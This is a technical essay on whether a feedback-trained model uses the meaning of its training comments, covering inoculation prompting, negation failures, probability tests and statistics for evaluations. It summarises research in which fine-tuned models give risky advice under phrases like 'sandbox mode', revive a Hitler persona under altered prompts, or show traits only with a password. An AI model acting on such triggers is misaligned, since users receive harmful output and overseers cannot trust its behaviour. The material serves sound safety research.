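Inoculation prompting uses training prompts that request an unwanted trait so that the model won't show the trait when those prompts are absent. Research on this method gives evidence both for and against the model using the meaning of the signal. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, which normally also makes them harmful in other ways, and compared four training prompts.

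- A general prompt described the model as malicious and evil.
- A specific prompt described it as writing code that often contains a subtle error.
- A placebo closely resembled the specific prompt, but mentioned only that users often ask for code.
- A meaningless trigger string described nothing.

The general and specific prompts greatly reduced the broader harmful behaviour when the researchers tested the model without them, but the placebo and the trigger string did not. If any fixed text were enough, the placebo should have worked about as well as the specific prompt.

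In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals when it was told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. An arbitrary string can therefore gain meaning through training, and whether it works as inoculation depends on what it already leads the model to do when the next stage of training begins.

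These results conflict somewhat with those of Riché and Warncke, who found that irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits. Both findings can be true if a fixed prompt has a modest effect whatever it says, and a relevant meaning adds to that effect.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the relative sizes of these two effects. The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a mode named by that token. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, using system prompts that placed it in this mode, and tested it without the token.

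| Training before the risky advice | Reduction in risky advice | Reduction in broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about unsafe behaviour in the mode | 31.5 points | 20.25 points |
| Documents about harmless topics, such as an AI that relates everything to baking in the mode | 9.33 points | 13.33 points |

The reductions are relative to models without such documents. The same system prompts without any documents gave no reduction. The meaning of the documents therefore mattered, but harmless documents, which didn't mention unsafe behaviour, still produced about two thirds of the reduction in broader misbehaviour. In a 550-billion-parameter model, the harmless documents did about as well as the unsafe ones. When the researchers taught the risky advice by reinforcement learning instead, the harmless documents failed to confine it.

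### Evidence that models ignore negation

Those experiments test how a prompt's meaning affects training. Changing the prompt after training tests whether the trained model uses that meaning, and the results are less favourable.

O'Brien and colleagues told three models from separate reinforcement learning runs that they were *not* in the special mode. One model misbehaved on both sets of test questions. Another still gave risky advice but misbehaved less on the broader questions, and the third improved on both. None fully avoided the bad behaviour. The researchers conclude that the models responded more to the token's presence than to its meaning in the sentence.

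They also replaced the token with ordinary words. In the fine-tuned model, a system prompt that mentioned "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate was 0% with all of these prompts. None of the three prompts contained the token, so the model was not matching one exact string. This is a safety failure, but in a test of an FCP the same result would count as a successful response to paraphrases.

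Part of the effect could come from the phrase "in … mode", which the test prompts shared with some of the training prompts. Testing a prompt with an unrelated word in that phrase, such as "You are an AI assistant in holiday mode", would help separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the word inside it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that prompts with the opposite meaning to the training prompt can also bring back a suppressed behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" on data that normally teaches it to adopt a Hitler persona when a question uses a certain format. When tested in that format, most of the models nearly always identified as Hitler with the training prompt and almost never without it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona at substantial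 rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some training runs to 90% in others. Models trained without the prompt showed no such pattern, so the test prompts alone don't explain the result.

With a different training prompt, the persona returned only under very similar prompts. The source of the training answers also mattered in another experiment, in which Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, it showed broader misbehaviour in 11.6% of test answers under the exact training prompt, and in none under a prompt asking for right answers. When another model had written them, the rate under the exact training prompt was 21.6%. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

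The FCP's own base model generated its first-stage training answers, which might be an advantage. But it generated them before the comments existed, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote its answers in response to the prompt.

### Teaching a model which differences matter

A model may ignore "not" because nothing in its training made the word useful. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained mostly on examples that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, under a prompt requesting the unwanted one. To supply the missing contrast, they added a small set of clean examples that showed only the wanted trait. They paired these examples with neutral, unrelated and negated prompts, and repeated them until they made up 25% of training.

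Across six combinations of model and traits, this reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't request it, including types of prompt absent from training. Repeating the clean examples just as often under the original prompt helped less, so the variety of prompts contributed to the reduction.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to show the unwanted trait only when the prompt contained a password. They tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one. Even the most effective of these produced much less of the trait than the correct password. In this case, the developer wants the model to respond to an exact string, and the training examples taught it to treat small changes as important.

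An FCP developer could use the same approach for negation by adding comments such as "not incoherent" to suitable correct answers. The negation test should then use other words, such as "not disorganised", to check whether the model has learned how "not" works or just another familiar phrase.

### The probability test

Behavioural tests require the model to generate new answers, which the tester then has to score. A probability test uses existing answers instead. The tester takes a question x, an answer o and the comment c that the answer received, and calculates how probable the model finds the answer after that comment. The tester then replaces c with c′, a comment on another answer to the same question:

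swapped gap = log₂ P(o | x, c) − log₂ P(o | x, c′)

The question and answer stay the same, so their difficulty, length and style can't explain the difference by themselves. A difference of 1 bit means the answer is twice as probable with the true comment as with the swapped one. For long answers, the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities.

Another version compares the true comment with no comment:

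gain = log₂ P(o | x, c) − log₂ P(o | x)

For an ideal model, whose probabilities match the true frequencies, the average gain has a standard interpretation. Averaging over all questions, comments and answers in their natural proportions gives

average gain = Σ P(x, o, c) log₂ [P(o | x, c) / P(o | x)] = I(o; c | x)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between answer and comment. It measures how much knowing the comment reduces uncertainty about the answer when the question is already known. It is zero if the comments are unrelated to the answers.

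The swapped gap equals the gain plus an extra term:

swapped gap = gain + [log₂ P(o | x) − log₂ P(o | x, c′)]

Suppose the tester draws c′ at random from the comments on that question, without regard to the answer. For any particular c′, the term in brackets then has the average

Σ P(o | x) log₂ [P(o | x) / P(o | x, c′)]

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if c′ leaves every answer's probability unchanged. The average swapped gap is therefore larger than the average gain whenever the comments carry any information. A wrong comment removes the same information as leaving the comment out, and it also misleads the model.

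### A case with two comments

Suppose a question has two equally common comments, one favourable and one unfavourable. Answers are correct 90% of the time under the favourable comment and 10% under the unfavourable one, so half of all answers are correct. All correct answers count as one outcome and all wrong answers as another. An answer fits its comment if it is correct with a favourable comment or wrong with an unfavourable one.

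| Answer and comment | Share of cases | Gain over no comment | Gap from the opposite comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fit | 90% | log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 | log₂(0.9 / 0.1) = 3.17 |
| They don't fit | 10% | log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 | log₂(0.1 / 0.9) = −3.17 |
| **Average** | | **0.53 bits** | **2.54 bits** |

If the tester draws the swapped comment at random, it matches the true comment half the time, and the gap in those cases is zero. The average gap is then half of 2.54, or 1.27 bits. Exchanging the comments on the FCP's paired training answers usually gives each answer the opposite kind of comment, which produces the larger gap. A report should therefore state how the tester chose the swapped comments.

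When control improves to accuracies of 99% and 1%, the average gain rises to only 0.92 bits, while the gap from the opposite comment rises to 6.5 bits. The gain can't exceed 1 bit here because there are only two outcomes. The gap has no upper limit, and a few answers with a probability near zero can dominate its average, so a tester should also report the median.

For comparison, the FCP's published accuracies of 68.5% and 17.1% would correspond to an average gain of about 0.21 bits if the two comments were equally common. This is a rough estimate, because those accuracies come from always choosing the most probable next token.

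### Measuring the gain in real models

A real model's probabilities don't match the true frequencies, so its average gain is not the true mutual information. It can even be negative, if the comments make the model's predictions worse. Researchers in machine translation use the same quantity to measure how much a model uses the surrounding sentences. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, call it conditional cross-mutual information:

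CXMI = average of log [q(y | x, C) / q(y | x)]

Here x is the sentence to translate, y is its reference translation, C is the surrounding text and q is the model's probability. Fernandes and colleagues use one model for both probabilities, because differences in training or design between two models could affect the result. Their model therefore has to work with and without context, so they train it on varying amounts of context.

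Most of the gain came from the first sentence of context, and further sentences added little. The researchers also checked the measure against a test in which the model must choose the German pronoun for "it". For individual sentences, the gain correlated at about 0.37 with whether the model needed the context to choose correctly. The measure therefore reflects useful context to some extent, but a high value for one sentence is weak evidence that the model used the context in a particular way. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) later extended the measure to single sentences and words. For an FCP, a word-by-word version could show whether a comment mainly affects the opening of an answer, the reasoning or the final result.

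The no-comment probability is a problem for an FCP because its training examples always included a comment. A developer could address this by including some empty comments in training. Otherwise, a tester can estimate P(o | x) by averaging P(o | x, c) over many comments on answers to the same question. The swapped gap avoids the problem because both comments are like those the model saw in training.

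Neither measure alone separates meaning from string matching. A model that had learned "A" for favourable and "B" for unfavourable could reach the full 0.53 bits. The tester can combine the measures with the behavioural tests by replacing each true comment with a paraphrase the model has not seen. If the swapped gap fell from 2.5 bits to 2.0, the model would have kept 80% of its response under the new wording. Negating both comments should reverse the sign of the gap if the model uses their meaning. The base model needs the same test, since it may already respond to some of the words.

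### Feedback that reveals its answer

A comment can also produce a large gap by giving away part of the answer. Suppose a wrong solution ends in 42 and its comment is "You got 42 because you added instead of multiplying". The comment makes that solution much more probable because a model can copy the number and the method from it without working out whether 42 is right.

Mutual information includes information that identifies the answer as well as information about its quality. If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers and each comment identifies exactly one of them, the gain is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Knowing whether an answer is correct can't add more than 1 bit. Vague descriptions can also produce a large gain in long answers, because small changes in many tokens add up. If a comment about style raises the log probability of each token by an average of 0.02 bits, it adds 12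 bits over a 600-token answer.

Gumaan found that a failed call in the transcript makes a model more likely to write the same call again. Replacing the exact call with an automatically generated description of the failure removed 76% of this effect. The model was mostly copying the call, but a tester who saw only the original change in probability might have concluded that it was using the error message.

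The FCP's general comments reduce this risk, although they can still reveal features of the response, such as its length or whether it contains code. The risk may be much greater in other feedback datasets, because useful criticism often quotes the mistake.

Several controls can separate quality from other information in the comment.

- **Score a different answer of the same quality.** The tester gives the model a comment on one correct answer and scores another correct answer to the same question. If the comment adds 12 bits for its own answer and 0.8 for the other, most of the gain is specific to the first answer.
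- **Swap comments between two correct answers.** Correctness is the same for both, so any gap must come from something else. The FCP's eight sampled answers per problem would often include a suitable pair.
- **Use the same general comments for every question.** A fixed comment such as "correct and clear" can't quote a particular solution, though it can still affect style.
- **Change only the verdict.** The tester compares "Correct: it reaches 42 by factoring" with "Incorrect: it reaches 42 by factoring", and scores a solution that does this. Both comments reveal the same number and method, so copying them can't explain a difference. If 42 is the right answer, a model that uses the verdict should find the solution more probable after the first comment, and if 42 is wrong, after the second.

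## Sample size, wordings and statistical tests

The result is usually a difference between two conditions, whether a tester measures accuracy, code or probabilities, and part of that difference can be due to chance. In a controllability test, chance can affect the result in four places.

| Source of variation | What another tester might get instead | Coverage in the FCP test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Different problems of the same kind | 500 problems |
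| Sampled answers | Different answers to the same problems | Four runs, with almost no random sampling |
| Wordings | Another comment of the same type | One comment per condition |
| Training runs | Another model from the same training procedure | Apparently one model |

Adding questions reduces the uncertainty from questions and sampled answers, but not the uncertainty from wordings or training runs.

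### The standard error of a difference

The FCP solved 68.5% of the problems under the fully positive comment and 61.1% under the neutral one. The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of its chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an accuracy p on n questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 2.1 points for the fully positive comment and 2.2 for the neutral one. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their 7.4-point difference would be √(2.1² + 2.2²), or about 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 1.5 to 13.3 points. The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be anything from slight to large.

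The interval applies to problems like those in MATH500, not just to the 500 in the test. In *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. A claim about how well an FCP follows comments on mathematics problems concerns generalized accuracy.

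### Pairing answers by question

Both conditions used the same 500 problems, so a tester can compare the two answers to each one. Luo and colleagues don't report these pairs, so the counts below are invented to match the published scores.

| | Right under neutral | Wrong under neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under fully positive** | 283 | 60 |
| **Wrong under fully positive** | 23 | 134 |

Going from the fully positive comment to the neutral one turns b = 60 right answers wrong and c = 23 wrong answers right. The difference is still (60 − 23) / 500 = 7.4 points, but its standard error is smaller:

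√([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n) = √([0.166 − 0.0055] / 500) ≈ 1.8 points

Pairing narrows the 95% interval to about 3.9 to 10.9 points, because problems that are easy under one comment tend to be easy under the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

*McNemar's test* uses only the 83 problems whose outcome changed. If the choice of comment had no effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

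(b − c)² / (b + c) = 37² / 83 ≈ 16.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In 83 flips, a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 60 to 23 less than once in 10,000 tries.

The *paired bootstrap* reaches a similar result by simulation. The software draws 500 problems at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps both answers to each. It calculates the difference in accuracy and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for measures whose interval has no convenient formula, such as a median length or a leakage share.

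Even without the actual paired results, the published scores limit the standard error of the 7.4-point drop to between 1.2 and 3.7 points. At the upper limit, the 95% interval would only just exclude zero. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and gives a rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That would be 2.1 points here, but the rule may not hold for two comments given to one model.

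### Repeated runs and sampled answers

Luo and colleagues averaged four runs with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Seeds have no effect on greedy decoding, because it always takes the most probable next token. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes its seeds under greedy decoding as only labels for repeat runs. It attributes the remaining variation between those runs to how servers and graphics processors carry out the arithmetic.

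The four FCP runs differed slightly. An accuracy of 68.5% is 342.5 problems out of 500, which no single run could produce, and the other three FCP scores also work out to a half problem. But nearly identical runs add little information, so counting them as 2,000 independent answers per condition would halve the unpaired standard error from 3.0 to 1.5 points without justification.

Sampling at random and averaging K answers to each problem gives more information. Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

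variance = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

Sampling more answers per problem reduces only the error from sampling. Wang found that, in comparisons between models on MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. Averaging many answers per problem could therefore cut the total standard error by more than half.

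Greedy decoding also removes the variation within questions, but Miller advises against using it for this. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. With many sampled answers, the remaining variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every chance into 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. Further runs can't reduce it.

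*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much results vary when only the evaluation seed changes. Across 20 runs of each of nine models, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. The paper recommends at least ten seeds for such small benchmarks. Scores on MATH500 varied less. Over three seeds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.6% (standard deviation 1.0) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 77.1% (standard deviation 1.2). Both averages are close to the scores in the FCP paper.

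Before running a test, the tester can estimate how many questions it needs. Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the paired difference on a single question. In the invented example v is 0.16, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,400 questions. With 500 questions, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 5 points.

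### Training runs

Testing one FCP on more questions measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show whether repeating the training would produce the same control. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation, 4.4 points, was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The weakest model also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its low score.

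A test on paired questions can't tell whether two models differ because of their training methods or because of variation between training runs. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two training runs of the same configuration with a paired bootstrap and found a significant difference. The difference between those two models was real, but it couldn't have come from the method, which was the same in both runs.

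A researcher can account for variation between training runs by training several FCPs, calculating the accuracy gap for each, and treating each gap as one observation. Suppose three FCPs had gaps of 51, 45 and 54 points between the fully positive and fully negative comments, giving an average of 50 and a standard error of 2.6. With only three observations, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side, from about 39 to 61 points, so three runs would be enough to confirm a gap of this size.

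Three training runs would not be enough for the smaller comparisons in the FCP paper. If runs varied by 4.4 points, as in the low-resource study, three would leave an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. In the main results on MATH500, the FCP's 4.9-point gain over its base model and its half-point deficit against RFT would both be well within that range.

### Wording as a random factor

The neutral condition used one comment, about a verbose solution that "could be streamlined", so the 7.4-point drop is evidence about the effect of that particular comment. Another comment that also called the answer correct but verbose might have lowered accuracy by 2 points or by 15.

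Psychologists call the mistake of generalising from a few examples as if they were the whole category the *fixed-effect fallacy*. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to research on prompts, which often uses a single generated answer to represent everything a prompt might produce. Using a single comment to represent a whole type of feedback raises the same problem.

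The remedy is to treat wording as a *random factor*, meaning that the tester regards the comments in the test as a sample from all the comments of that type. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. For N questions and V wordings, with one answer to each combination, a simplified version is

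variance of the average = σ²_question / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_remaining / (N × V)

If the tester uses only one wording, adding questions does not change the middle term. In Messing's analysis of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model answers, ordinary 95% intervals that ignored such choices contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they became narrower without becoming more accurate.

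Suppose different wordings of the same type of comment have a standard deviation of 4 points. With one wording per condition, this adds a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points to the difference. Combined with the 1.8-point standard error from the paired questions, the total standard error is 5.9 points, and the 95% interval for the 7.4-point drop runs from −4.2 to 19.0. The drop would therefore not be clear evidence that neutral comments in general lower accuracy. Ten wordings per condition would narrow the interval to about 2.4 to 12.4. The 51.4-point gap between the fully positive and fully negative comments would remain clear even with one wording each.

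Giving all 500 problems ten wordings in each of four conditions would take 20,000 answers. A smaller design draws a new comment of the right type for each problem, which takes 2,000 answers and spreads the effect of wording over hundreds of comments. Luo and colleagues did this with favourable comments in their main results, and the score was within one problem of the score for the single fully positive comment. That comment therefore seems typical, assuming both scores come from the same model. The other three conditions have no such check.

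Using each wording on many problems has a different advantage, which is that the tester can measure how much wordings vary. A *mixed model* estimates this along with the effect of the condition:

log-odds of a right answer = condition effect + question effect + wording effect

The statistical model treats the question and wording effects as random and estimates the spread of each. A handful of wordings is too few to estimate the spread between wordings reliably. In a simulated example with four prompts, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimated a variance of 0.053 between prompts, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

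### How much wording affects accuracy

Researchers disagree about how sensitive models are to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions without changing the right answers. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
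|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions, the change most like rewording a comment, had little effect on most models. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised language may have made the questions easier. Messing also found small differences on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

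Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from scoring methods that reject right answers given in an unexpected form. They tested Gemma 2 on a science benchmark with 12 prompt templates. With a conventional scoring method, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On MATH, where the scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy was stable with either method.

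Changes in wording can alter many individual answers in both directions and leave average accuracy almost the same. When human readers checked answers to 50 of the MATH problems, only 68% of the problems had the same verdict under all 12 templates. This helps explain why Romanou and colleagues report that changes in wording can account for up to half of the variance in whether individual answers are right, while Messing finds that prompts contribute 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy.

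These studies used wordings that were supposed to have no effect. An FCP is trained to respond to the comment, so it may be more sensitive to small changes in its wording. Dubiński and colleagues found extreme sensitivity in models they had trained with a prompt asking for an answer that "a well-known 20th-century person" might have given. The full prompt brought out the Hitler persona 90% of the time. Without "well-known" or "20th-century", the persona never appeared.

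### Multiple comparisons

Four conditions form six pairs, and the FCP test has three measures, which makes 18 possible comparisons for one model. If no comment had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here 18, giving 0.28%. If the samples are treated as independent, the 7.4-point drop has a probability of about 1.4% under chance alone, so it would not meet this threshold. With the invented paired counts, it would meet it easily. The *Holm correction* is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/18, the next with 5%/17 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

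A tester can avoid most of this penalty by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating the other results as exploratory. The main comparisons might be accuracy under favourable versus unfavourable comments, and the code ratio with versus without a mention of code.

Choosing the wording after seeing the results is a hidden form of multiple comparison. Messing cites a study of research that used language models to label data. It found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects. Luo and colleagues call their four comments representative but don't explain how they chose them. Drawing the comments at random from each type, before generating any answers, would remove the doubt about whether the results influenced the choice.

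### Testing for no change

In a controllability test, a claim that a comment has no effect needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to be important. Examples are the claims that a placebo does not change accuracy and that the feedback has no effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester first chooses a margin, such as 5 points. One test must reject a true difference of −5 or lower, and the other a true difference of +5 or higher. If each test uses the 5% level, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

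Instruct scored 76.2% under the fully positive comment and 77.4% under the fully negative one, a difference of −1.2 points. Treating the scores as independent samples gives a 90% interval for the difference of −5.6 to 3.2, which doesn't establish equivalence within 5 points. If Instruct solved 17 problems only under the positive comment and 23 only under the negative one, a paired analysis would give an interval of −3.3 to 0.9, which would establish equivalence within 5 points but not within 3.

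Whether two models count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to be important. The two training runs that differed significantly were 0.013 apart, and the interval for that difference fits inside the wider margin.

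*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a margin of 3 percentage points to test whether inoculation prompting works equally well on three base models, two of which had pretraining data chosen to encourage good behaviour. The strongest prompts reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. The margin is nearly half of that reduction, so the method could have worked only a little more than half as well on one model as on another and still have counted as equivalent. The low final rates on all three models are more convincing than the equivalence result.

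Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, set a stricter rule before collecting the main data. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times to prefer some answers over others, then tested whether its accuracy on three tasks, each with 160 questions, had stayed within 5 points of the starting level. A task passed only if two 90% intervals, one for variation between training runs and one for variation between questions, fell inside that 5-point margin and at least seven of the eight runs were individually within it. Yuan applied no correction for multiple comparisons because a claim that the model had kept its accuracy on every task required all three tasks to pass.

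Extracting details from financial filings passed, with an average change of −0.55 points. Sorting requests into categories fell by 30 points. Writing structured commands fell by 3.52 points and failed. The eight runs of that task agreed closely, with an interval of about −4.6 to −2.5, but the interval across questions was too wide, so the result might not hold for other commands of the same kind.
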